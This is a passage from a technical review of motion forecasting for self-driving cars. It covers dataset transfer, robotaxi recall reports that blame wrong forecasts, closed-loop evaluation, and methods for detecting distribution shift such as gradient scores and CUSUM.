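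Indirect evidence also favors variety over volume in training data. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by measuring how "surprised" a model is by new scenes, not how far its forecasts are from the truth. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) found that driving agents trained on Waymo did better on nuPlan, a dataset for planners, than agents trained on nuPlan itself. It attributes this to Waymo's greater variety. However, those agents choose the ego vehicle's actions, and a good driving policy may transfer more easily than a precise forecast.

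Adding data indiscriminately may also be wasteful if some of it is irrelevant to the target city. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, tried to predict which datasets transfer well to which. They converted 24 datasets to a common format and tested all 552 ordered pairs on three-second forecasts. One network turned the road users in each scene into lists of 32 numbers, and the researchers summarised each dataset by the mean and spread of those lists. They then compared datasets using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which depends on direction. For two bell curves with the same mean and standard deviations $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_Q$, it is

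$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\ln\frac{\sigma_Q}{\sigma_P}+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{2\sigma_Q^2}-\frac12 .$$

If $P$ is narrow ($\sigma_P=1$) and $Q$ is broad ($\sigma_Q=3$), the divergence is 0.65, but it is 2.90 if the roles are reversed. A measure like this can therefore represent cases where a varied dataset covers a uniform one but the uniform one does not cover the varied one.

Westny and colleagues report that a smaller divergence strongly correlates with better transfer, both with and without extra training on the target data. Part of that correlation is unsurprising, because the 24 datasets range from pedestrians on a campus to cars on German motorways, and nobody would expect a forecaster trained on one to work well on the other. A developer choosing between two sets of city traffic needs finer distinctions. The learned summary may also reflect whether the data was recorded from a drone or a car, so two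 datasets can appear far apart even if people drive the same way in both.

*STEP* (2025) tests transfer more directly by comparing three kinds of forecaster on the same German roundabouts: those trained on Argoverse 2, those trained on the roundabouts, and those trained on Argoverse 2 and then given a twentieth of the usual training on the roundabouts. Using the same roundabouts for all three keeps differences in difficulty from affecting the comparison. If the brief extra training closes most of the gap between the first two, a company entering a new city could correct its forecaster with relatively little local driving data, but it would first have to know that the forecaster needed correcting.

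## Forecast failures on public roads and their effect on driving

A company sometimes learns from a crash that its forecaster needs correcting. If it decides the software had a safety defect, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The report describes the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy, which for a robotaxi is usually a software update. In a few of these reports, the company itself blames a wrong forecast.

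### A towed pickup in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving in the shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane struck the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

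The filing blames an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion, but it doesn't describe the forecast, and its field for the cause is blank. Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned, so the pickup never lined up behind the tow truck.

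A car normally travels in the direction it points, and a forecaster may rely on this. Suppose the pickup moved at 10 metres per second with its body at 15 degrees to its direction of travel. A forecast that it would travel the way it pointed would move it sideways at $10\sin 15^\circ = 2.6$ metres per second, a full lane width in less than 1.5 seconds. If that was towards the turn lane, the Waymo car's forecaster would have predicted that the road ahead would clear. This is a guess, since Waymo has not published the forecast or explained what its update changed.

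The sight would have been odd but easy to handle for a driver, who would only need to see that the two vehicles were moving together and stay behind them. The scene is therefore not deceptive in the sense used here. Still, two cars made the same mistake within minutes, which suggests a systematic fault rather than an unlucky measurement.

### A braking bus in San Francisco

The scene in Cruise's 2023 recall was much more ordinary. On 23 March 2023, an articulated city bus pulled out of a stop ahead of a driverless Cruise car, and the car ran into the back of it. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains the error step by step:

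1. The software detected both sections of the bus.
2. The bus moved into the car's lane, and its rear section hid the front one.
3. The bus began to brake. The software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it.
4. The car started braking too late.

The rear section was clearly visible and slowing down. Extrapolating its recent motion would have shown the gap closing, but the software gave more weight to its prediction for a section its sensors could no longer detect.

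Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, about ten weeks before the crash. The timing makes a design mistake a more likely cause than an unfamiliar scene, because buses are common in San Francisco and had not changed that January. The filing doesn't mention injuries, but Claims Journal (2023) reported that there were none and that the car had moderate damage.

### Cases from 2022 and 2025

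The Zoox crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 resembles the earlier example of a car waiting in a side road. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) says that when a vehicle crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds above 40 mph that the vehicle would keep coming. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the robotaxi slowed and steered right to avoid the other car, but that car had stopped to give way, and the two collided.

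Of these cases, this one best fits the idea of a deceptive scene, because drivers meet cars like this every day. It is also the only one in which the company says the forecast was confident. Zoox concluded from simulation and analysis that the problem arose only above 40 mph, probably because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 27 m to stop from 40 mph and 10 m from 25 mph, so at lower speeds it can wait longer to see what the other driver does.

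Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) describes a crash on 3 June 2022. A Cruise car was turning left while an oncoming vehicle approached at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. The software predicted that the vehicle would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so it braked the car. The vehicle instead left the lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. Many drivers would have made the same prediction, because the lane was a sound cue to where the vehicle would go. The cue failed because the other driver broke the rules, and the police report put most of the fault on that driver.

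The fifth case followed a software release in August 2025 that, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo's cars are designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software in some cars that had stopped for a school bus determined that they were in its way, and the cars drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo says the remedy makes its cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way.

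| Case | Vehicles covered | Harm | First software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, towed pickup | 444 | No injuries, minor damage | After 9 days |
| Cruise, braking bus | 300 | No injuries, moderate damage | After 2 days |
| Zoox, car in driveway | 270 | No injuries | After 8 days |
| Cruise, left turn | 80 | Side collision; filing doesn't mention injuries | After 33 days |
| Waymo, school buses | 3,067 | No collisions, 12 traffic citations | 44 days after the first known event |

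These cases show that forecasts fail on public roads, in cars with full sensor sets and detailed maps, and that the failures can end in a collision. Experiments on recorded data could not show this. But the filings contain no information on whether similar scenes were missing from the training data, so none of the cases is a confirmed out-of-distribution failure.

### What the filings leave out

Recall reports can't show how often forecasts go wrong, because a wrong forecast that leads to no crash, citation or complaint rarely appears in them. The number of crashes $N_c$ in $N$ encounters depends on two probabilities:

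$$N_c \approx N \times P(\text{wrong forecast}) \times P(\text{crash}\mid\text{wrong forecast}).$$

Cruise's 2022 filing is unusual in giving $N$. It reports one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. This is equally consistent with a forecaster that was wrong in 1% of turns, with one crash per 1,236 wrong forecasts, and a forecaster that was wrong in 0.01% of turns, with one crash per 12 wrong forecasts. The crash rate is itself uncertain because it is based on a single event, and its 95% confidence interval runs from one crash in 22,000 turns to one in five million.

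According to the school bus filing, Waymo's own monitoring found the first known event, which had drawn no citation. Companies normally don't publish such findings. They also record near misses and safety-driver takeovers, which would be far better evidence of how often forecasts fail, but outsiders seldom see these records.

The company itself supplied this account of the cause, and companies have reasons to describe a problem as rare and solved. In a chronology for another 2025 recall, Zoox reports that one of its cars wrongly predicted a collision in April 2024 and braked too hard, and a motorcycle hit it from behind. Zoox told NHTSA that this was not a defect, but filed the recall almost a year after the crash "in light of NHTSA's position". The error might never have appeared in a recall report if NHTSA had not insisted.

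The regulator's description can also differ from the company's. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) covers unsafe sideways moves, such as merging into an occupied lane. Avride attributes these to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", which could mean a bad forecast, a bad plan or both. NHTSA had reviewed videos of the crashes three months earlier. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened its investigation, lists 16 crashes and one alleged minor injury. Besides the lane changes, it describes cars that failed to slow for stopped or slow vehicles ahead and cars that struck stationary objects.

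Even when a company is candid about a crash, it is hard to tell which part of the system was at fault. The bus crash involved a wrong forecast, but it could also be called an error in tracking a hidden object. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that one of Waymo's November 2026 recalls followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and then something briefly blocked the officer from view. The article doesn't say whether a forecast played any part.

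A company's claim to have fixed the problem also needs checking. Waymo finished its school bus update in November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it was reviewing had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

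Many robotaxi recalls have no obvious connection to forecasting. For example, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded lanes, and Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) concerns smoke that the software may fail to detect. A count of forecasting recalls would therefore be a poor measure of forecasting's share of all failures, especially because companies differ in how much of the cause they disclose.

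### When a forecast error changes the plan

A forecast affects the road only through the planner. Let $s$ be the scene, $\tau$ the true future motion of the other road users and $\hat\tau$ the forecast. The planner $\pi$ chooses a path for the ego vehicle, and $R$ scores how well the car then drives. The cost of the forecast error is

$$L = R\big(\pi(s,\tau),s\big)-R\big(\pi(s,\hat\tau),s\big).$$

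If the planner would choose the same path either way, $L$ is zero, however many metres the forecast is off.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose an ego vehicle is 2 m wide and its planner is set to keep at least 0.5 m of space at its side. A car 1.8 m wide is merging from the next lane. The planner reacts if the centre of that car is forecast to come within $1+0.5+0.9=2.4$ m of the ego vehicle's centre line. In three seconds the merging car's centre will actually be 2.0 m from that line, leaving 10 cm between the two vehicles. Meanwhile, another car is driving away down a side road.

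| | Error on merging car | Error on departing car | Average error | What the ego vehicle does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.8 m (puts it 2.8 m away) | 0 m | 0.4 m | Holds its speed and nearly touches the merging car |
| Forecaster B | 0 m | 8 m | 4 m | Makes room |

Forecaster B's average error is ten times forecaster A's, but the ego vehicle drives safely with B because the large error concerns a departing car whose path never meets its own. A's error is small but puts the forecast on the wrong side of the planner's threshold. Most road users in Waymo's recordings are background agents, much like the departing car. When vehicles pass close together, as in SafeShift's held-out scenes, ordinary forecast errors become dangerous.

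Forecasting software can lead to a crash by missing a real conflict or by predicting one that never happens. The first error led to the Cruise car hitting the bus. The second led to the Las Vegas crash, the left-turn crash and the motorcycle crash, where the software's reaction put the car in the wrong place or stopped it too abruptly. Making the planner more cautious wouldn't prevent both kinds of crash, because braking hard for every car in a driveway would cause rear-end collisions.

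How long a forecast error lasts also matters. Planners usually recompute the path several times a second, so a single bad forecast may only make the car hesitate. Frequent replanning more than halved the collisions in the simulation by Cao and colleagues, but it helps only if the next forecast is better. The pickup in Phoenix stayed at the same angle, so each new forecast probably repeated the mistake until the car reached the pickup.

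### Displacement error and driving in closed loop

In a *closed-loop* test, the simulated car carries out its plan, and its new position becomes part of the next scene. Errors can therefore build up or correct themselves, as they do on the road. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on 9,059 nuScenes scenes to see whether displacement error predicts how well the car drives. They cite two earlier papers that questioned this link, Phong and colleagues (2023) for the planner's decisions and Shridhar and colleagues (2020) for safety and comfort.

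The researchers trained MTR, Autobot and Wayformer on Waymo data, so the nuScenes scenes also tested how well the forecasters transferred to another dataset. Each forecaster gave the same planner six predicted paths per road user. A driving score combined collisions, jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) and travel time. For each forecaster, Da and colleagues calculated the correlation between forecast error and driving score across the scenes. They reversed the sign of the error so that a higher value means a better forecast, and a useful measure should therefore correlate positively with the driving score.

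| Correlation | MTR | Autobot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (−ADE) with overall driving | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| Accuracy (−ADE) with efficiency | −0.29 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| Accuracy (−ADE) with discomfort | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy (−ADE) with collisions | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Spread of forecasts with overall driving | −0.59 | 0.61 | −0.59 |
| Combined score with overall driving | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

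In the first row, the car drove worse in scenes with more accurate forecasts, the opposite of what would be expected. Measuring accuracy by FDE or by the best of six forecasts gave similar results. Accuracy was also almost unrelated to collisions, the outcome that matters most for safety.

The correlations compare different scenes for one forecaster, and scenes differ in more than forecast quality, so they don't show that accurate forecasts harm driving. In a traffic jam, for instance, vehicles hardly move, so errors in metres are small, but the ego vehicle makes slow progress and keeps stopping and starting. Errors are larger on an open road, where driving is smooth. The second and third rows fit this explanation, since scenes with small errors had lower efficiency and more discomfort. The study gives no average driving score for each forecaster, so it can't show whether switching to a more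 accurate one would make driving better or worse.

As a replacement for displacement error, Da and colleagues propose a score that also rewards *spread*, meaning how widely a forecaster's paths fan out. Their argument is that a planner at a busy junction needs to know everything the other driver might do, while on a quiet motorway it mainly needs one accurate path. A small network estimates the probability $P_c$ that a scene is critical, and the score is

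$$P_c\times\text{spread}+(1-P_c)\times(-\mathrm{ADE}).$$

This combined score is the only measure tested that correlated positively with overall driving performance for all three forecasters. The relationship is weak, since squaring the correlations shows that the score accounts for only 3% to 7% of the variation in driving performance, compared with 12% to 16% for ADE, whose correlation has the wrong sign. The claim that the score correlates more strongly with driving performance than the usual measures do is therefore true only in the sense that its correlation has the right sign. Spread alone has the strongest correlations, but their sign changes between forecasters, so a developer would need to know the sign for a particular forecaster before using it. The published correlations also cover only one planner, and another might react quite differently to the same forecasts.

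A paired test would separate the effect of forecast errors from that of scene difficulty. The simulator would run each scene twice with the same planner, once with the forecasts and once with the recorded future instead. The difference in driving score would be $L$, as defined above. The comparison is most reliable over the first few seconds, because once the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path, real drivers would have reacted to it, and the recording no longer shows what they would have done.

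## Whether a forecaster's own signals reveal its failure

An early warning of a wrong forecast can only use signals available at the time of the forecast. Researchers have tried the likelihood a forecaster assigns to its own paths, disagreement between several forecasters, the density of training scenes in the forecaster's internal representation, and the error in reconstructing a vehicle's recent track. On the Shifts dataset, most of these signals barely distinguish new cities from the familiar one. A newer gradient-based signal separates them better, but it may not identify which forecasts are wrong.

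### Why each signal can stay low

Many forecasters output a bell curve for each future position. If the curve is round with standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-likelihood at its centre is

$$\ln q = -\ln(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

The likelihood that a forecaster assigns to its own predicted path depends only on the width of its probability curve. If the curve is narrow at an unfamiliar junction, the forecaster assigns its predicted path a high likelihood, wherever the car actually goes.

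An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained from different random starting points. The networks should agree where the training data determine the forecast and differ elsewhere. Filos and colleagues measure this disagreement as the variance of the log-likelihoods that the networks assign to the same path. They expect it to be low in familiar scenes and high in unfamiliar ones.

Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024), in *Stochasticity in Motion*, measure it with entropy, written $H$, which is zero for a certain outcome and one bit for a fair coin toss. If network $k$ predicts the distribution $p_k$, then

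$$\underbrace{H\big(\text{mean of the } p_k\big)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\text{mean of the } H(p_k)}_{\text{data uncertainty}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{model uncertainty}} .$$

Data uncertainty arises when a driver may do either of two things, and more training data can't remove it. Model uncertainty, $I$, comes from a lack of training data. The next table shows an invented example in which two networks forecast whether a car will turn left or right at a T-junction.

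| Probability of a left turn from each network | Total | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 100% and 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the car turns right in the last case, both networks are wrong and every measure is zero. Networks trained on the same recordings can easily make the same mistake, as the three forecasters on bent roads did despite their different designs. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025) also cites studies in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty were strongly correlated, so separating them may add little.

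A density model scores the output of a forecaster's *encoder*, the part that turns a scene into a list of numbers. It learns which lists are common in training and gives rare ones a high score. But training only teaches the encoder to keep details that improve forecasts on the training data. If the encoder discards the detail that makes a street unfamiliar, the street's list looks common and gets a low score.

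Reconstruction uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a track and rebuilds it. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis object in *Forecasting the Past* that such methods confuse complicated inputs with unusual ones. For example, a car driving steadily in a new city has a simple track that is easy to rebuild, while a track from stop-and-go traffic in a familiar city may be harder.

Like any check on the inputs, all four signals also miss a change in how drivers behave after an identical scene.

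### Close to chance on Shifts

De Vita and colleagues collected earlier results on distinguishing the familiar Moscow scenes in Shifts from the shifted ones in Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv. The table compares these results with those of their own method.

| Signal | Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of its own paths | BC, one network | 52.8% |
| Likelihood of its own paths | BC, five networks | 52.1% |
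| Likelihood of its own paths | DIM, one network | 51.8% |
| Likelihood of its own paths | DIM, five networks | 50.9% |
| Density in the encoder | HiVT variant | 56.8% |
| Gradient | HiVT variant | 71.0% |

The first four results come from Malinin and colleagues. In their ensembles, each network proposes ten paths and every network scores all of them. The program keeps the five paths with the highest average log-likelihood and uses the negative of their average score as the uncertainty. Unlike the variance that Filos and colleagues proposed, this score reflects disagreement only indirectly, when one network assigns a low likelihood to a path that another proposed. The results therefore show that this score fails on Shifts, but not that every measure of disagreement would.

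Malinin and colleagues suggest that data uncertainty may be large in every scene. If so, a busy junction in Moscow could produce more uncertainty than a quiet street in Ann Arbor. They had more success with machine translation, where an ensemble's likelihood distinguished Reddit comments from news text with an AUROC of 80%. The comments contained slang, spelling mistakes and emojis, so people could have spotted that shift easily.

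The density result comes from Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*. They used a version of the forecaster HiVT whose encoder describes each vehicle with 128 numbers, and modelled the training data as a mixture of six bell curves. They chose six because it gave the best AUROC on the development set, which contains labelled shifted scenes. A real monitor would have no examples of the next shift to use in choosing that number. With a forecaster that predicts paths of fixed width, the same method reached 59.3%.

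Distelzweig and colleagues report more encouraging examples from nuScenes. Total uncertainty generally rose with minADE, and model uncertainty helped identify unfamiliar scenes. But they created those scenes by deleting part of a vehicle's history or the map to imitate a perception fault. A simple program could detect many such gaps by counting missing positions, whereas the input from a new city is complete.

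### Forecasting the recent past

De Vita and colleagues start from the idea that unfamiliar scenes produce unusual gradients. A gradient requires a loss, which compares a forecast with the truth, and the true future is unknown while the car is driving. They therefore test the network on the past:

1. Take a trained forecaster and freeze its encoder, so that its forecasts don't change.
2. Split each five-second history of 25 positions into an early part of 12 positions and a later part of 13.
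3. Stretch both parts to 25 positions by interpolation, to match the lengths that the forecaster was built for.
4. Train a new decoder to forecast the later part from the encoder's output for the early part and the surrounding scene.
5. On the road, run this decoder on the latest history, compare its forecast with the later part, and calculate how strongly the loss depends on the input to the decoder's last layer.

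With $L_{\text{past}}$ for the loss and $h$ for the input to the last layer, the score is the length of the gradient:

$$S=\lVert\nabla_h L_{\text{past}}\rVert_2 .$$

A large value means a small change in the network's internal numbers would greatly change how well it fits the track. The method needs no labelled examples of unfamiliar scenes.

The loss itself scores only 51% on Shifts, possibly because either a vague forecast or a wrong one can produce a high loss. For a single position with predicted spread $\sigma$ and error $e$, the loss is $\ln\sigma+e^2/(2\sigma^2)$ up to a constant, and its gradient with respect to the predicted position has size $e/\sigma^2$.

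| Forecast | Spread | Error | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague but centred correctly | 2 m | 0 m | 0.69 | 0 |
| Narrow but wrong | 0.5 m | 0.83 m | 0.69 | 3.3 |

The loss is the same in both rows, but the gradient is large only for the narrow, wrong forecast. This illustration is simplified, because the real score also depends on the predicted spread and the weights of the last layer.

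De Vita and colleagues tested how much each part of the method contributes. They compared their decoder with an ordinary autoencoder and with a masked one, which fills in randomly hidden positions. The table gives the AUROC on Shifts for the loss and for gradients taken at different places in the network.

| Task | Loss | Gradient at last layer | Gradient at encoder's output | Gradient over all parameters |
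|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the whole track | 50.0% | 50.6% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| Fill in hidden positions | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% | 57.5% |
| Forecast the later part | 51.0% | 71.3% | 60.2% | 58.7% |

Only one combination of task and layer exceeds 70%. The other gradient-based combinations score between 50% and 60%, much like the density model. The paper doesn't explain why the last layer works so much better for this task, and it mentions no separate data for choosing the layer. The score may therefore be somewhat lower than 71% on a dataset where nobody has compared the layers.

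### Right turns, left turns and fast driving

The researchers also created shifts in Argoverse by removing one kind of driving from the training data. They trained a separate HiVT forecaster for each case and compared the gradient with three standard methods for detecting unusual encoder outputs.

| Removed from training | Kernel density | One-class SVM | Isolation forest | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
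| Right turns | 56.1% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| Fast driving | 70.8% | 61.6% | 65.4% | 79.2% |

Right turns are routine for any driver, so they are deceptive in the second sense for a forecaster trained without them. The fast driving is ordinary too, because the researchers set the limit at the median speed in the training data, which a car could exceed in normal traffic.

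But the right-turn test probably covers more than right turns. Its program adds up the changes of direction along a track, giving a positive total for a left turn, a negative total for a right turn, and zero for straight driving. The published rule removes every track with a total below 1, which includes straight driving. The left-turn rule also removes straight driving. If the researchers applied these rules as printed, the first forecaster trained almost entirely on left turns, an unrealistic training set.

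A more serious problem is that the direction of the score can change between datasets. Unfamiliar scenes have larger gradients on Shifts, as the method assumes, but often have smaller ones on Argoverse. When they are smaller, a monitor that raises an alarm for large gradients would flag the wrong scenes, and an AUROC of 71% would become 29%. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training failed to converge after they removed so many tracks, and report that results varied between runs on Argoverse but were stable on Shifts. An engineer who doesn't know what the next shift will be can't check the direction in advance.

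### Missed scenes and false alarms at 71%

Using the gradient score as a monitor requires an alarm threshold. The paper gives no rates of missed scenes or false alarms, so the next table is based on the assumption that the scores of familiar and shifted scenes follow two bell curves of equal width. It uses a threshold at which 10% of familiar scenes cause a false alarm, applied to the 26,865 familiar and 9,939 shifted test scenes in Shifts.

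| Signal | AUROC | Shifted scenes caught | Shifted scenes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 990 | 8,950 | 2,690 |
| Likelihood, one BC network | 52.8% | 1,180 | 8,760 | 2,690 |
| Density in the encoder | 56.8% | 1,480 | 8,460 | 2,690 |
| Gradient | 71.0% | 3,070 | 6,870 | 2,690 |

Under this assumption, the gradient flags 31% of the shifted scenes. Flagging 90% of them would also mean flagging 69% of the familiar scenes. The real figures could be better if some shifted scenes have extreme scores.

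Shifted scenes make up 27% of the test set, but they would be rarer in a city the forecaster was trained on. If 100 of every 10,000 scenes were shifted, the detector would catch 31 of them, miss 69 and raise 990 false alarms. About 97% of its alarms would be false, and a car that slowed down for every alarm would often delay the traffic behind it needlessly.

The score would be more useful for recognising a new city, where almost every scene is shifted. Averaging it over ten independent scenes would raise the AUROC from 71% to about 96% under the same assumption. Consecutive scenes on one street are not independent, so a car would need more than ten scenes to reach that figure.

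### An unfamiliar scene or a wrong forecast

Detecting unfamiliar scenes is a different task from detecting wrong forecasts. If a forecaster predicts a car's position to within 20 cm in Ann Arbor, a city unfamiliar to it, an alarm is correct for the first task but false for the second. The reverse is true if it misses a lane change in Moscow, which is familiar. Malinin and colleagues similarly note that a model can be accurate on shifted data and inaccurate on rare cases from its own training distribution. They want uncertainty to indicate the likely error, whatever its cause.

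To measure this, they rank all forecasts by uncertainty and replace them with the true path a few at a time, starting with the most uncertain, until none are left. The measure is the average error over the whole process. A good signal removes large errors early, which lowers the average. Wiederer and colleagues report both this measure and shift detection for their HiVT forecaster. The last column shows what share of the possible improvement over a random order the signal achieves.

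| Ranked by | Shift detection (AUROC) | Remaining error | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50% | 0.536 m | 0% |
| Density in the encoder | 56.8% | 0.440 m | 28% |
| Width of the forecast | 50.3% | 0.244 m | 84% |
| Error predictor | 52.3% | 0.232 m | 88% |
| True error | about 54% (estimate) | 0.190 m | 100% |

The error predictor is a small network trained to estimate the forecast error from the encoder's output, using scenes whose future is known. It ranks errors best among the tested signals but hardly detects the shift. The density model detects the shift better but ranks errors poorly, so Wiederer and colleagues use both.

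The estimate in the last row shows why a signal can do well at one task and poorly at the other. The forecaster's average error, weighted by its confidence in each path, rises only from 1.03 m in Moscow to 1.23 m in the shifted scenes, while errors within each group vary enormously. If the errors are log-normal with the same relative spread in both groups, even someone who knew every error exactly could detect the shift with an AUROC of only about 54%. A score near 50% is therefore not evidence of silent failure, and a detector that reaches 71% must be responding to something other than the size of the errors.

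Guo and Su describe failures under distribution shift as often silent, but these results only partly support that. The error predictor was trained only on data from Moscow, yet its ranking reduced the remaining error by 56% compared with a random order in the shifted scenes, and by 57% in the familiar ones. It could still underestimate every error in a new city without changing the ranking. Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey that forecasters often underestimate uncertainty in novel or interactive scenes, and that researchers have paid little attention to correcting this.

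Much of the ranking is also easy. In the evaluation data for Shifts, about 434,000 vehicles are tagged as stationary and 475,000 as moving in some direction. If the forecasts for stationary vehicles were almost perfect and the tested vehicles had the same mix, a rule that trusted those forecasts and ranked the others at random would reach a remaining error of about 0.28 m, or 74% of the possible improvement. The rule could not match this exactly, since some stationary vehicles start moving, but a high score still does not require much ability to tell which forecasts will fail in difficult traffic.

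De Vita and colleagues do not test whether larger gradients accompany larger forecast errors. Their closest experiment uses Highway, a simple driving simulator. They trained the method on collision-free episodes and measured its score one second before a crash. The score distinguished crashes from safe driving with an AUROC of 96.1% at intersections and 95.8% at roundabouts, compared with 64.3% and 85.1% for an autoencoder. The crashes were both failures and unlike anything in the training data, so the experiment can't show which of the two the score detected. The method was also monitoring a planner rather than a forecaster, and vehicles one second from a collision may already be moving in obviously unusual ways.

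### Simple predictors of failure

A network's internal signals are useful for predicting its failures only if they add to what can be observed from outside. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether they do for VAD, an end-to-end driving system that plans the ego vehicle's path. They counted a plan as a failure if its average distance from the recorded path exceeded 2 m. A small network that received VAD's internal planning numbers predicted these failures with an AUROC of 86.8%. Another that received only the ego vehicle's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 92.4%. Adding the internal numbers to those inputs produced no statistically clear improvement.

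The researchers define failure partly by the planned path, so using that path as an input may give the second network an unfair advantage. They therefore repeated the comparison with failures such as coming too close to a vehicle or touching the edge of the road, which depend on other information. Using the internal numbers still did not clearly improve the results. On LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from camera images, a density model reached at most 72.9%, a network trained on the internal numbers reached 78.0%, and one given only LaneSegNet's output reached 82.5%.

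Neither system forecasts surrounding traffic, but the comparison would be just as useful for a system that does. A fast car's forecast errors are larger in metres, so speed alone probably predicts many of them. For the gradient method, De Vita and colleagues compare only signals from inside networks. They give no result for simple features such as speed, lane width or the number of vehicles, which could also differ between Moscow and Ann Arbor.

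Some failures give no warning that any signal could detect. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) reports that its forecaster's failures on Argoverse 2 commonly come from movements that nobody could anticipate from the input, and often from gaps in the map, such as missing driveways. In one scene, a vehicle stops well before an intersection for no known reason. A good forecaster could include a stop among its possible paths, but nothing shows that this driver will stop until the vehicle brakes.

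## Detecting a shift from the sequence of prediction errors

Guo and colleagues monitor a forecaster by comparing each forecast with what the vehicle then did. They look for a *change point*, the unknown moment when the errors start to follow a different distribution. Unlike a check on the forecaster's input, this method can detect a change in how drivers behave after an identical scene, and it raises no alarm about an unfamiliar street where the forecasts are still good. The drawback is that it can measure an error only after the vehicle has moved.

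### Adding up weak evidence

A run of fairly large errors is better evidence of a shift than one large error, because ordinary driving produces some large errors too. Guo and colleagues add up this evidence with *CUSUM* (short for "cumulative sum"), a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control.

Let $f$ be the density of errors in normal driving and $g$ their density after a shift. The evidence in a single error $\varepsilon_t$ is its log-likelihood ratio

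$$\ell_t=\ln\frac{g(\varepsilon_t)}{f(\varepsilon_t)},$$

which is positive if the error is more typical of shifted driving and negative if it is more typical of normal driving. If the shift began at step $k$, the evidence for it by step $n$ is the sum of $\ell_k$ to $\ell_n$. Earlier errors don't count, because they follow $f$ whether or not a shift comes later. Nobody knows $k$, so CUSUM uses the start that gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative:

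$$W_n=\max\Big(0,\ \max_{1\le k\le n}\ \sum_{i=k}^{n}\ell_i\Big).$$

All of these sums include $\ell_n$, and the most that the earlier steps can add to it is $W_{n-1}$. The program therefore only has to remember one number:

$$W_n=\max(W_{n-1}+\ell_n,\ 0),\qquad W_0=0 .$$

It raises an alarm when $W$ reaches a threshold $b$.

As an invented example, suppose that errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m, and that the shift raises the mean from 2 m to 3 m. Then $\ell$ is the error in metres minus 2.5. In the table, the shift begins at step 4.

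| Step | Error (m) | $\ell$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.4 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.7 | +0.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 3.9 | +1.4 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 3.6 | +1.1 | 3.3 |

A single error would not be enough to detect the shift, since a shifted error exceeds a normal one only 76% of the time, but the sum keeps growing anyway. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give an example with a much smaller shift. They raise the mean of a random sequence by a tenth of its standard deviation, which is too little to see in a plot of the values, and CUSUM detects the change 60 samples later. With half the threshold, it would have raised a false alarm long before the change.

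### Delay and false alarms

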